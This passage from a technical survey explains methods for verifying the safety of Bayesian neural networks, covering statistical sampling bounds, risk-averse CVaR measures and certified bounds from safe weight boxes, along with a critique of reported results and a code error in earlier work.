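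The other experiments used attacks instead of a verifier. On 50 images from the full MNIST set, the dropout BNN did relatively well against weak attacks, but HMC did better against stronger ones. Each image took about 120 seconds on average.

The traffic signs came from two classes of the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB). The network had a convolutional layer and about 4.3 million weights. It was much less robust than the digit networks under all three inference methods. HMC gave the most robust BNN in every test, but sometimes a less accurate one. The study therefore proposes using the robustness estimate alongside accuracy to choose between models.

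An error of 0.075 is small enough for such comparisons but too large to distinguish a robustness of 0.95 from 1. The confidence level also applies to each image separately, so if each of 50 estimates has a 7.5% chance of being off by more than 0.075, three or four such errors would be unsurprising. To be 92.5% confident that all 50 are within 0.075, a tester can divide $\delta$ by 50, which raises the Okamoto sample size from 292 to 640 networks per image.

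### When an attack replaces the verifier

A successful attack proves that a network is unsafe, but an attack can also fail on an unsafe network. If the tester counts every network that survives as safe, the estimate of safety can be too high.

Suppose 10% of the networks in a posterior are unsafe and the attack breaks 60% of those. As the sample grows, the share of networks that survive approaches 94%, although $P_{\text{safe}}$ is 90%. The confidence interval therefore narrows around the wrong value. The statistical guarantee applies only to the probability of surviving this particular attack. It supports an upper bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$, but a safety argument needs a lower bound.

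In the BNN study, the researchers repeated the attack experiments with a weaker attack that takes a single gradient step. The robustness values changed slightly, which they attribute to the attack's weakness. The ranking of the inference methods stayed the same, which supports the comparison between them, but the results don't show how many unsafe networks both attacks missed.

If the tester counts an incomplete verifier's "unknown" results as unsafe, the verifier can underestimate the share of safe networks in the sample but not overestimate it. Running both the verifier and the attack on every sampled network gives a range. For example, if the verifier proves 80% of the networks safe and the attack breaks 7%, the share of safe networks in the sample is between 80% and 93%. The tester then has to widen this range to allow for sampling error.

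### Averaging over the worst outcomes

A count of safe networks treats a narrow failure and a disastrous one alike, and an ordinary average can hide the disastrous ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks*, therefore measure how bad the worst outcomes are on average. Their measure, conditional value at risk (CVaR), comes from finance. Let $X$ be a quantity for which higher is worse, with cumulative distribution function $F$. For a risk level $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

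$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha[X] = \inf\{t : F(t) \ge 1-\alpha\}, \qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X] = \mathbb{E}\big[X \mid X > \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha[X]\big].$$

The first expression is the threshold that cuts off the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes, and the second is the average of the outcomes beyond it. This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the one in the stopping rule. With $\alpha = 0.25$, CVaR is the average over the worst quarter of outcomes, and with $\alpha = 1$ it is the ordinary mean. In classification, $X$ is the highest probability of any wrong class minus the probability of the correct class. It ranges from $-1$, for a confident correct answer, to $1$, for a confident mistake.

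The method draws both networks and inputs at random and collects the resulting outputs. It encloses them in a polytope, a region with flat faces, whose face directions the user fixes in advance. Each face moves outward until it touches the furthest sampled output. For $d$ outputs and $L$ faces, the required number of samples is

$$N \ge \frac{1}{\eta}\cdot\frac{e}{e-1}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + d + L\right).$$

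With probability at least $1 - \beta$, a new random output then falls outside the polytope with probability at most $\eta$. In an MNIST example with two outputs, 16 faces and $\eta = \beta = 0.05$, this guarantee requires 665 samples. The paper calls the enclosure sound, but up to 5% of outputs may lie outside it, so it is not sound in the sense used in verification.

A second guarantee is that the sample CVaR is within a margin $H$ of the true CVaR with probability at least $1 - \beta$. On MNIST, with $H = 0.1$ and 95% confidence, estimating the mean of all outputs requires 2,520 samples, the mean of the worst half 9,835, and the mean of the worst quarter 38,844. The largest requirement in the paper is about 1.7 million samples, for a robot-arm task. These guarantees assume independent outputs. If a tester runs one sampled network on many inputs, the outputs are correlated and the stated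 confidence no longer follows.

The results for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, show why the worst outcomes matter. Each value has a margin of 0.1:

| Change to the image | All outcomes | Worst half | Worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise | −0.191 | 0.443 | 0.885 |
| Rotation | −0.119 | 0.525 | 0.964 |
| Contrast | −0.152 | 0.562 | 0.849 |

The averages in the first column are negative, which suggests the classifier is usually right, but it is confidently wrong in the worst quarter of cases. On MNIST, by contrast, even the worst quarter averaged $-0.986$ or lower under all three changes.

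Zhang and colleagues also report tighter ranges than *BNN-DP*, computed in less time. On MNIST, their range has a width of 0.2 and takes about 1 second to compute, compared with 1.572 and 25 seconds for *BNN-DP*. However, *BNN-DP* covers every input in $T$, including the worst one, while the sampling method averages over randomly chosen inputs and could miss a small region that an attacker would find. The user also sets the width of the sampling method's range in advance by choosing $H$, which determines the number of samples.

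### Whether statistical bounds are strong enough

Wicker and colleagues (2020) object that statistical methods "cannot give certified guarantees for the computed values", and they consider such guarantees important in safety-critical applications. Unlike a certified bound, which always holds for the posterior it analyses, a statistical bound is wrong with probability up to $\delta$, and one cannot tell from the output whether it is wrong. This probability also applies only to a single planned run, so a developer who repeats a test with $\delta = 0.05$ until it gives a favourable result no longer has 95% confidence in that result.

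The usual reply is that the chance of error, $\delta$, can be made negligible. After about 5,200 draws without a failure, one can conclude that the failure probability is below 0.4%, with $\delta$ at one in a billion. For a manufacturer who installs one sampled network, $\delta$ then hardly matters compared with the risk, up to 0.4%, that the network is unsafe. Certified methods also leave a risk that the installed network is unsafe whenever their lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$ is less than 1.

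The reply does not help with very small failure probabilities. Showing at 95% confidence that fewer than one network in a million is unsafe takes about 3 million sampled networks, all of them safe. The MNIST experiments handled at most 292 networks in 120 seconds, or at least 0.4 seconds per network, so 3 million would take at least two weeks. Showing the same for one in a billion would take about 39 years, though the work can run on many machines in parallel.

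Sampling scales to large networks in the number of draws it needs, but each draw still requires a proof that the sampled network is safe. The BNN study obtained such proofs only for small patches of an image and a network with 512 hidden units. For the traffic-sign network with 4.3 million weights, it used attacks instead of proofs, so those results are not lower bounds on safety.

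## Certified bounds from safe regions of weights

One can obtain a certified bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$ by proving that every network with weights in some region is safe, then calculating the region's posterior probability. Wicker and colleagues introduced an algorithm for this in 2020, and later work has improved its search for safe regions and corrected an error in its code.

### From safe outputs to safe weights

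Once $T$ and $S$ are fixed, each weight vector either meets the specification or fails it. Let $H$ be the set of all weight vectors that meet it:

$$H = \{w : f^w(x) \in S \ \text{ for every } x \in T\}$$

A sampled network is safe exactly when its weights lie in $H$. If $q$ is the density of the approximate posterior, then

$$P_{\text{safe}}(T,S) = \int_H q(w)\, dw.$$

This identity only restates the definition, but it replaces a question about outputs with one about a region of weight space. Computing $H$ exactly is infeasible for a realistic network, but a part of $H$ is enough for a lower bound. If $\hat H$ is a safe weight set, meaning that it lies entirely inside $H$, then

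$$\int_{\hat H} q(w)\, dw \le P_{\text{safe}}(T,S),$$

because the density is never negative and the missing part of $H$ can only add to the total.

Upper bounds work the same way. If $\hat K$ contains only unsafe weight vectors, $P_{\text{safe}}$ is at most one minus the probability of $\hat K$. The 2020 paper computed only lower bounds, and Wicker and colleagues added upper bounds in 2023. A box of weights is unsafe if every network in it fails on the same input. An adversarial attack can suggest such an input, and bound propagation can then confirm that every network in the box fails on it.

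Both papers build their regions from boxes, which set a lower and an upper limit for each weight. Boxes suit bound propagation, which works with intervals. A box's probability is also easy to calculate when the approximate posterior treats the weights as independent.

### The algorithm step by step

The 2020 algorithm takes a number of draws $N$ and a weight margin $\gamma$, which sets the size of the boxes:

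1. Draw a weight vector $w'$ from the approximate posterior.
2. Build a box around $w'$ by extending each weight in both directions by $\gamma$ standard deviations. (The printed pseudocode multiplies $\gamma$ by the variance, but the accompanying code uses the standard deviation.)
3. Push $T$ and the box through the network together, to obtain limits that enclose every possible output.
4. Keep the box if all the outputs within those limits are safe. Otherwise, discard it.
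5. After $N$ draws, calculate the total probability of the boxes that remain.

The draws only determine which boxes are tested. Step 4 proves each box safe before it counts toward the bound, so an unlucky series of draws can make the bound loose but not false. If no box passes, the lower bound is zero, which is correct but doesn't show whether the BNN is safe. The choice of $\gamma$ sets the size of the boxes, and a larger box contains more probability but is less likely to pass.

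Step 3 can use intervals. Suppose a weight $W$ lies in $[W^L, W^U]$ and the activation it multiplies lies in $[z^L, z^U]$. If either factor is held still, the product is linear in the other, so its extreme values occur at the corners:

$$W^L z^L, \quad W^L z^U, \quad W^U z^L, \quad W^U z^U$$

For $W \in [-1, 2]$ and $z \in [0, 3]$, the products at the four corners are $0$, $-3$, $0$ and $6$, so $Wz$ lies in $[-3, 6]$. Adding the smallest value of each product to the smallest bias gives a lower limit for the weighted sum, and adding the largest values gives an upper limit. Most activation functions never decrease, so applying the function to both limits gives the interval for the next layer. If a function both rises and falls, one can split the input interval into pieces on which it only rises or only falls.

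As with fixed weights, interval bounds are loose when several quantities depend on the same input. Suppose $x$ lies in $[0, 1]$, one hidden unit computes $wx$ with $w \in [1, 1.2]$, another passes on $x$ unchanged, and the output is the first minus the second. The two units have the intervals $[0, 1.2]$ and $[0, 1]$, so interval propagation puts the output in $[-1, 1.2]$. But the output equals $(w-1)x$, so its true range is only $[0, 0.2]$.

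Linear bound propagation avoids some of this loss by carrying formulas through the layers instead of numbers. The difficulty is the product $Wz$, which is not linear when both factors vary. Neither $W - W^L$ nor $z - z^L$ can be negative, so their product cannot be negative either. The same holds for $W^U - W$ and $z - z^L$. Multiplying out these two products gives a pair of McCormick inequalities, named after the mathematician Garth McCormick:

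$$Wz \ge W^L z + W z^L - W^L z^L$$
$$Wz \le W^U z + W z^L - W^U z^L$$

The right-hand sides are linear in $W$ and $z$. In the example, $z = x$ and $z^L = 0$, so the bounds become $x \le wx \le 1.2x$. Subtracting $x$ shows that the output lies between $0$ and $0.2x$, which is the exact range.

Activation functions get linear bounds as well. For example, if the input $t$ of a ReLU ranges from $-1$ to $3$, the output is at least 0 and at most $\tfrac34(t+1)$. Chaining the bounds from layer to layer gives a lower and an upper bound on the network's output, both linear functions of the input and all the weights. The extreme values of a linear function over a box are easy to find, because each variable can be set separately to one of its endpoints.

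Both methods give better results if they treat the specification as part of the last layer. Suppose a network scores class A as $W_A z$ and class B as $W_B z$, with $W_A \in [2, 3]$, $W_B \in [1, 1.5]$ and $z \in [0.5, 1]$. Bounding the two scores separately gives at least 1 for A and at most 1.5 for B, so the check fails. But the difference between the scores is $(W_A - W_B)z$, and $W_A - W_B$ is at least 0.5, so A's score is higher by at least 0.25.

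The computation needed for interval propagation grows in proportion to the number of layers, while linear propagation grows with the square of that number. In the 2020 tests on aircraft collision avoidance, linear propagation took about five times as long as interval propagation, for example 723 seconds instead of 136 for one property.

### The probability inside a box

Suppose the approximate posterior is Gaussian with independent weights, and weight $j$ has mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$. The probability of a box with limits $l_j$ and $u_j$ is then a product with one factor per weight:

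$$\prod_{j} \frac12\left[\mathrm{erf}\left(\frac{u_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j\sqrt2}\right) - \mathrm{erf}\left(\frac{l_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j\sqrt2}\right)\right]$$

Each factor is the probability that one weight falls between its limits, written using the error function (erf), which software libraries compute to high precision.

If the boxes do not overlap, their probabilities can be added. Otherwise, the sum counts the shared parts more than once. The overlap of two boxes is itself a box, so the same formula gives its probability, but an exact correction for $M$ boxes may need up to $2^M - 1$ terms. Subtracting only the probabilities of the pairwise overlaps still gives a valid lower bound. This is one of the Bonferroni inequalities, which Wicker and colleagues use in their 2023 paper.

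Other posteriors need a different calculation. With HMC, each box shrinks to a single point, and the algorithm verifies the sampled networks one by one. For Gaussian posteriors with correlated weights, the 2020 paper proposes estimating the integral by random sampling. The boxes are still certified, but their estimated probability has a sampling error, so the result is not a certified bound.

### An example with two weights

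The two-weight network from Batten and colleagues, $f^w(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_2 \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x))$, is small enough to check by hand. The input is $x = 1$, and an output is safe if it is at most 1. Suppose the weights are independent standard normal variables. The network is unsafe only if both weights are positive and their product exceeds 1, which happens with probability 0.052. The true value of $P_{\text{safe}}$ is therefore about 0.948.

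In the first box, both weights lie in $[-1, 1]$. The inner ReLU returns a value in $[0, 1]$, its product with $w_2$ lies in $[-1, 1]$, and the output lies in $[0, 1]$, so every network in the box is safe. Each weight falls in $[-1, 1]$ with probability 0.683, so $P_{\text{safe}}$ is at least $0.683^2 = 0.466$. Any larger square centred on the origin would fail, because the product at its upper right corner would exceed 1.

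But negative weights do no harm in this network. Extending the lower limits to $-3$ leaves the upper limit of the output at 1, and the box $[-3, 1]^2$ has a probability of $0.840^2$, or about 0.706. Two more boxes cover other safe areas:

| Range of $w_1$ | Range of $w_2$ | Why the box is safe | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $[-3, 1]$ | $[-3, 1]$ | The product never exceeds 1 | 0.706 |
| $[-3, 0]$ | $[1, 3]$ | The inner ReLU returns 0 | 0.078 |
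| $[1, 3]$ | $[-3, 0]$ | The outer ReLU returns 0 | 0.078 |

These boxes touch only along their edges, so their probabilities add up to a lower bound of 0.862. Most of the missing probability lies under the curve $w_1 w_2 = 1$, where one weight is above 1 and the other is small and positive. Thinner boxes can fill more of this area, but no finite number of them can fill it completely.

The box $[1, 3]^2$ gives an upper bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$. The product exceeds 1 everywhere in the box except at one corner, so all other networks in the box are unsafe. The box has probability 0.025, so $P_{\text{safe}}$ is at most 0.975.

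### An error in the 2020 code

Calculating the probability of a union of boxes requires multiplying the probabilities of the weight intervals within each box before adding up the boxes' probabilities. Batten and colleagues found that the code released with the 2020 paper reversed this order. For each weight, it combined the intervals from all the boxes and calculated their total probability, then multiplied these totals over the weights.

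An example with two boxes shows the effect. Suppose there are two standard normal weights, and one verified box contains all pairs in which both weights are negative and the other all pairs in which both are positive. Each box has a probability of 0.25, so the correct total is 0.5. In the reversed order, the intervals for each weight cover every negative and every positive number, so their total probability is 1 for each weight, and the product is also 1. This result wrongly includes the two quadrants in which the weights have opposite signs, which were not verified.

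The three safe boxes in the table above give an even worse result. Their intervals, combined weight by weight, cover $[-3, 3]$ for both weights, so the code's method would return $0.9973^2 = 0.995$. This supposed lower bound is larger than the true value, 0.948, because it includes the unsafe box $[1, 3]^2$. With $M$ boxes and $n$ weights, the reversed order can count up to $M^n$ combinations of intervals, but the algorithm has verified only $M$ of them.

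Batten and colleagues asked two machine-learning experts to check this part of the code without telling them it might contain an error, and both found the same error. The algorithm printed in the paper is correct, but Batten and colleagues say the values the code produced are large overestimates.

This affects several of the 2020 paper's claims. Wicker and colleagues had reported that for a network with two hidden layers of 512 units, the certified bound came within 5% of an estimate from 500 sampled networks. Batten and colleagues ran the corrected code on the same network and got an average bound of only 22%, although their settings may have differed. The values of 0.9701 and 0.9867 for the "climb" advisory also come from the 2020 paper and were computed from 9,000 sampled boxes. Batten and colleagues recomputed results for image classifiers, but not for collision avoidance. Without a corrected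 calculation, the two values do not prove that fewer than 3% of the sampled networks are unsafe.

### Why the number of weights matters

In the two-weight example, a box extending three standard deviations on either side of the mean would contain more than 99% of the probability. For a network with many weights, a box of this size contains almost none, because each additional weight multiplies the probability inside the box by 0.9973. Batten and colleagues point out that with 1,000 weights this probability is already less than 0.08.

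| Number of weights | Probability within ±3 standard deviations | Half-width needed for a probability of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.995 | 1.9 standard deviations |
| 100 | 0.763 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.067 | 3.9 |
| 100,000 | about $10^{-117}$ | 4.9 |
| 1,000,000 | about $10^{-1174}$ | 5.3 |

Adding more boxes of the same size does not solve the problem. With 10,000 weights, a box of ±3 standard deviations contains at most $2 \times 10^{-12}$ of the probability, so reaching 0.9 would take about 500 billion boxes even if none overlapped. Batten and colleagues conclude that the number of boxes needed grows exponentially with the number of weights. Wicker and colleagues (2023) state that the number of samples must grow quadratically with the number of hidden neurons, but for boxes of fixed width the product formula supports the exponential estimate.

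A box of a given size contains the most probability when it is centred on the mean. A box centred on a random draw contains less, because the draw differs from the mean in every weight. On average, a box of ±3 standard deviations around a random draw contains 96.6% of the probability for each weight, which for 1,000 weights comes to about $10^{-15}$ of the total probability.

The last column of the table looks more encouraging. The box for a million weights needs to be only about 1.4 times as wide in each direction as the box for 1,000. The main difficulty is proving that a box that wide is safe.

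If a unit adds up 512 activations, each equal to 1 and multiplied by an independent weight with standard deviation $\sigma$, the sum typically varies by about $\sqrt{512}\,\sigma$, or $23\sigma$. But a box that lets each weight vary by ±4.9 standard deviations also contains networks in which all 512 weights are at their upper limits, which shifts the sum by about $2{,}500\sigma$. Such networks are practically impossible under the posterior, yet the proof has to cover them, along with similar extremes in every other unit. The verifier therefore has to allow for about a hundred times more variation than sampled networks normally show.

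The product formula also casts doubt on results in the 2023 paper. One of its tasks is to predict the strength of concrete from eight inputs with a network of 100 hidden units, which has 1,001 weights and biases. Wicker and colleagues report using 10 boxes of ±2 standard deviations, which together can contain at most $10^{-19}$ of the probability. Yet they typically certified a $P_{\text{safe}}$ above 0.7 for input changes up to about 0.03.

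The collision-avoidance study in the same paper has a similar problem. It used five weight boxes of ±2.5 standard deviations on networks with around 5,000 parameters, and reported lower bounds above 0.98 for 74% of the input boxes. Either these weight boxes were wider than the paper states, or the calculation overstated their probability. The 74% figure is unreliable until someone explains the discrepancy.

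### Boxes that grow

Useful boxes have to be wide, but not so wide that they fail the check. The 2020 algorithm uses the same weight margin for every box. If the margin is too large for a particular image, all the boxes fail, and if it is too small, they pass but contain almost no probability.

Batten and colleagues choose the size of each box separately. Their first method, Pure Iterative Expansion, starts with a small box around the sampled weights and widens it by a step in every direction each time it passes the check. When a box fails, the method keeps the last one that passed.

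In the two-weight example, suppose the draw is $(0.5, 0.5)$. A fixed margin of 1 gives the box $[-0.5, 1.5]^2$, which fails because $1.5^2$ is more than 1, so the draw contributes nothing. A fixed margin of 0.2 gives a safe box, but its probability is only 0.020. Expanding the box in steps of 0.1 reaches $[0, 1]^2$, which has probability 0.117. The next box, $[-0.1, 1.1]^2$, fails because $1.1^2$ is more than 1.

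This method still stops expanding the box in every direction as soon as expanding it in one direction makes the safety check fail. The second method, Gradient-guided Iterative Expansion, uses the network's gradient at the sampled weights to find which changes make the output safer, and multiplies its steps in those directions by $1 + \rho$. At $(0.5, 0.5)$, lowering either weight lowers the output. With $\rho = 6$, a deliberately large value, each step extends the box by 0.1 upwards and 0.7 downwards. After five steps the box is $[-3, 1]^2$, with probability 0.706.

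If the gradient for a weight is zero, the method takes larger steps in both directions. The gradient can be zero, for instance, when the weight feeds into an inactive ReLU, so small changes to the weight have no effect. The gradient describes the network only near the sampled weights, because other ReLUs may switch on or off further away. The method is still sound because it checks every box before keeping it.

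With the same draws and starting size, plain expansion can never give a smaller bound than fixed boxes, because its first box is the fixed box. Batten and colleagues state that this also holds for the gradient-guided version, and say only that the proof is similar. As printed, however, the gradient-guided algorithm extends even its first box according to the gradient, and this larger box may fail where the fixed one would have passed.

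A draw of $(-0.5, 2)$ with a margin of 0.4 gives a counterexample. The fixed box contains only negative values of $w_1$, so it is safe. The gradient is zero there, and with $\rho = 2$ the first extended box reaches $w_1 = 0.7$ and $w_2 = 3.2$, whose product is 2.24. This extended box fails, so the method keeps nothing. Checking the fixed box first would restore the guarantee.

### Results on image classifiers

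Batten and colleagues compared the three methods on nine networks. To make the comparison fair, they gave each method the same number of linear-bound calculations per image. They also searched for the best fixed box size for the 2020 algorithm. Calculating the gradients added at most 3.3% to the running time.

The first eight networks in the table classify MNIST digits, and their names give the number of hidden layers and the units in each. The last network classifies small colour photographs from CIFAR10 into ten classes. The three columns on the right show the certified lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$, averaged over the test images.

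| Network | Accuracy | Largest change to a pixel | Fixed boxes | Growing boxes | Growing boxes with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1×128 | 96% | 0.025 | 26.0% | 56.9% | 58.4% |
| 1×256 | 94% | 0.025 | 22.0% | 50.0% | 51.2% |
| 1×512 | 94% | 0.025 | 10.0% | 35.0% | 37.3% |
| 2×256 | 92% | 0.001 | 72.0% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| 2×512 | 82% | 0.001 | 22.0% | 22.0% | 26.1% |
| 2×1024 | 68% | 0.001 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
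| 2×50 | 96% | 0.01 | 58.6% | 67.3% | 71.8% |
| 2×150 | 92% | 0.001 | 49.8% | 54.9% | 56.4% |
| CIFAR10 | 72% | 0 | 22.0% | 27.1% | 35.6% |

Growing boxes more than doubled the bounds for the networks with one hidden layer and raised the bounds for the others by between 0 and about 14 percentage points. On the one-layer networks, most of the gain came from letting the boxes grow, and the gradients added only one or two points. The gradients can matter much more on individual images, and for one CIFAR10 image they raised the bound from 36.5% to 97.8%.

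Every method gave a lower bound of zero for the 2×1024 network, which has about 1.9 million weights. A lower bound of zero is compatible with any value of $P_{\text{safe}}$, so this result does not show that networks sampled from it are unsafe. Batten and colleagues also estimated $P_{\text{safe}}$ by sampling 50 networks and checking each with interval propagation. For most of the Bayesian neural networks, even the best certified bounds were below these estimates.

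The CIFAR10 result shows how difficult uncertain weights are on their own. The permitted change to the image is zero, so $T$ contains a single input. Only the last three layers have uncertain weights, and the five convolutional layers before them are fixed. Even so, the average certified probability that a sampled network classifies the image correctly is only 35.6%. For a single input, one could estimate this probability more simply by running a few thousand sampled networks and counting the correct answers.

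### Narrow posteriors

The six MNIST networks from the 2020 paper, from 1×128 to 2×1024 in the table, have very narrow posteriors. Batten and colleagues put the standard deviation of these networks' weights at around $10^{-5}$. They trained the 2×50 and 2×150 networks themselves, and those weights have standard deviations of around $10^{-3}$.

A rough calculation shows the effect of the weights' standard deviation. An MNIST image has 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1, and a network with about 100,000 weights needs a box of ±4.9 standard deviations to contain 90% of the probability. With a standard deviation of $10^{-5}$, variation in the weights can shift the input of a first-layer unit by at most $784 \times 4.9 \times 10^{-5}$, or about 0.04. With a standard deviation of $10^{-3}$, the maximum shift is about 3.8, which can easily switch a ReLU on or off.

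A BNN with such a narrow posterior therefore behaves almost like a single fixed network. If the network at the posterior mean is clearly safe or clearly unsafe for an image, nearly all the sampled networks share that result. Consistent with this, 89.1% of the correctly classified images had a certified bound above 99.9% or below 0.1% for the 1×256 network. The average of 51.2% therefore mostly means that the bound was near 100% for about half of the images and near 0% for the rest, not that about half of the sampled networks were safe for a typical image.

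Certifying these BNNs is much easier than certifying ones with substantial uncertainty, but adds little beyond ordinary verification of the mean network. The two networks with broader posteriors are a more meaningful test. They also withstood attacks better. When an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.05, accuracy was 70% for the 2×50 network and 54% for the 2×150 network, compared with 42% or less for the older networks. Batten and colleagues attribute this to the broader posteriors, although the new networks also differ in size and training.

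These networks are also small, with about 42,000 weights in the 2×50 network and about 142,000 in the 2×150 network. With a standard deviation of $10^{-3}$, their weights vary much less than under the prior, which had a standard deviation of 1.

### Tighter checks and restricted posteriors

The check in step 4 is a separate component, so a better verifier can replace it without changing the rest of the algorithm. Batten and colleagues expect tighter verification to certify wider boxes and to lose less precision as the network gets larger. Computation time is a practical obstacle, because the expansion methods repeat the check for every new size of every box. In the MNIST experiments, plain expansion took 8 steps to reach a meaningful bound and up to 13 to reach its best one.

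*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, by Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, tightens linear bounds for networks with fixed weights. The method runs sampled inputs through a network to estimate the range of values inside it. The estimated ranges are narrower than the certified ones, so the linear bounds fit more closely, with almost no extra computation. But a sample can miss the most extreme values, so if the box check relied on such estimates, the bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$ would again hold only with some probability.

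Another option is to change the BNN instead of improving the bound. In a control setting, *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) describes a method that computes a safe set of weights and then restricts the posterior to that set. Every network the system can then draw is safe, even if the set originally contained only a small share of the probability. However, the restricted distribution is no longer the one inferred from the data, and it may express much less uncertainty.

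## Certified bounds on the averaged prediction

To bound $P_{\text{safe}}$ from below, a method can leave out every network it has not verified. An averaged prediction includes all the networks, so a proof of decision robustness has to allow for the unverified ones too. For a classifier, the task is to find two numbers for each class $c$ that enclose

$$\mathbb{E}_w\big[\mathrm{softmax}_c(f^w(x))\big] \quad \text{for every } x \in T.$$

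The decision is robust if the lower bound for the correct class exceeds the upper bounds for all other classes. In regression, the two bounds enclose the mean output $\mathbb{E}_w[f^w(x)]$.

### Why the network with mean weights is not enough

A fixed network with every weight set to its posterior mean does not, in general, compute the BNN's average prediction. Verifying that network therefore does not generally verify the average. Suppose the weighted sum entering a ReLU is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With mean weights the sum is 0, so the ReLU returns 0. Averaged over the posterior, the ReLU's output is 0.399, because positive sums pass through and negative sums become zero instead of cancelling them.

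For a sum $\zeta$ with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the average is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}(\zeta)] = m\,\Phi(m/s) + s\,\varphi(m/s),$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution and the density of a standard normal variable. To derive this, write $\zeta = m + su$ with $u$ standard normal. The ReLU is active when $u > -m/s$, which happens with probability $\Phi(m/s)$. Integrating $m$ over that range gives the first term, and integrating $su$ gives the second. With $s = 1$, the average is 3.0004 for $m = 3$, so the mean network is almost right there. For $m = -1$ the average is 0.083, and the mean network returns 0.

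These errors all have the same sign, because a ReLU's average output is never below its output at the average input. If a hundred units each have an average output of 0.399 and feed into the next layer through weights with mean 0.1, they contribute 3.99 on average, but nothing in the mean network.

### Worst cases over boxes of weights

Wicker and colleagues adapted their weight boxes to the averaged prediction in 2023. Let $J_1, \dots, J_M$ be boxes that do not overlap, and let $P(J_i)$ be the posterior probability of each. Bound propagation gives a lower limit on the probability of class $c$ across all inputs in $T$ and all networks in a box. The networks outside the boxes might give the class a probability of zero, so

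$$\mathbb{E}_w\big[\mathrm{softmax}_c(f^w(x))\big] \ge \sum_i P(J_i) \min_{x' \in T,\; w \in J_i} \mathrm{softmax}_c(f^w(x')).$$

The upper bound uses the maximum in each box and assumes that every network outside the boxes gives the class a probability of 1.

Suppose the boxes hold 0.9 of the posterior probability, and every network in them gives the correct class a probability of at least 0.7. The lower bound is then $0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.63$, which proves the decision correct. If no network in the boxes gives the class a probability above 0.95, the upper bound is $0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 = 0.955$.

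A box can raise the lower bound on the averaged prediction even if it contains unsafe networks. If one box holds 0.6 of the probability and every network in it gives the correct class at least 0.8, it contributes 0.48 to the bound. A second, separate box that holds 0.3 of the probability and guarantees only 0.45 adds 0.135. The total is then 0.615, which is above 0.5 and therefore certifies that the averaged prediction favors the correct class.

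With HMC, each box shrinks to a single sampled network, and no probability lies outside the boxes. A Gaussian posterior always leaves some probability outside them, which makes the bound useless in regression because the outputs of networks outside the boxes are unbounded. The paper's regression experiments report only $P_{\text{safe}}$.

Another weakness is that the method evaluates each weight box at that box's own worst input. In the earlier example with ten networks and ten inputs, each network gives the correct class a probability of 0.1 on a different input. The method therefore returns 0.1, although the true average is 0.82 on every input. Smaller weight boxes would not help, but dividing $T$ into smaller sets would. With one input per set, the method recovers 0.82.

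Wicker and colleagues applied these bounds to the aircraft collision-avoidance task. The gap between the upper and lower bounds averaged 0.11, with a maximum of 0.72, for a BNN trained with HMC, and averaged 0.08 for one trained with variational inference. The formulas imply that the gap is at least one minus the total probability of the boxes, so a gap of 0.08 requires boxes that hold at least 92% of the posterior. But the boxes described in the paper hold less than $10^{-26}$ in total. The same discrepancy affects the paper's $P_{\text{safe}}$ results. The HMC figures do not have this problem.

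### The traffic-sign network

The largest network in the 2023 paper distinguishes two kinds of German traffic sign, "construction ahead" and the 50 km/h speed limit. It has two convolutional layers, one fully connected layer and 471,000 parameters, and each colour image it takes as input consists of 2,352 numbers. The dataset has 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images.

The BNN was 98% accurate after standard training, but the certification method could not certify a single image. The researchers therefore used a robust training method that several of them had published in 2021. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) describes this training method as sampling networks from the BNN during training and applying interval propagation to each one. The resulting worst-case outputs enter the likelihood, so a weight vector gets a high likelihood only if it also classifies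 slightly altered images correctly. This encourages robustness but does not by itself certify it, because the training checks only the sampled networks. It also changes the likelihood, so the result is no longer the weight posterior of the original model.

After 200 passes through the data, the robustly trained BNN was 72% accurate. Wicker and colleagues then allowed every colour value to change by up to 2/255 and reported that 53.8% of 250 test images were certifiably classified correctly. Each certification took 34 seconds on average. In a two-class task, 72% is a steep fall from 98%, and the researchers consider the accuracy too low for deployment.

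The certificates are also in doubt, for the same reason as the collision-avoidance results. A lower bound from this method cannot exceed the total probability of the boxes used to compute it. The paper describes three boxes of ±3 standard deviations, which for this network hold less than $10^{-550}$ of the posterior, yet it shows a speed-limit sign with a certified lower bound of 0.81. The 53.8% therefore needs to be recalculated independently before anyone relies on it.

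### The functional Lagrangian

Berrada and colleagues bound the average without dividing the weight space. Let $c$ be the probability of some wrong class minus the probability of the correct one. If the average of $c$ is below zero for every input in $T$, that wrong class can never win. Write $X_0 = x$ for the input, $X_k$ for the random activations after layer $k$, and $X_L$ for the final scores. Now choose any functions $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_L$ that assign a number to each possible vector of activations. Then

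$$\mathbb{E}[c(X_L)] = \mathbb{E}[\lambda_1(X_1)] + \sum_{k=1}^{L-1} \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_{k+1}(X_{k+1}) - \lambda_k(X_k)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[c(X_L) - \lambda_L(X_L)\big],$$

because all the added terms cancel. Replacing each part by the largest value it could take gives an upper bound:

$$\max_{x_0 \in T} \mathbb{E}[\lambda_1(X_1) \mid x_0] + \sum_{k=1}^{L-1} \max_{x_k}\Big(\mathbb{E}[\lambda_{k+1}(X_{k+1}) \mid x_k] - \lambda_k(x_k)\Big) + \max_{x_L}\big(c(x_L) - \lambda_L(x_L)\big)$$

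Each maximum now involves the randomness of at most one layer, so the maxima can be computed in parallel. This step assumes that the weights in different layers are independent.

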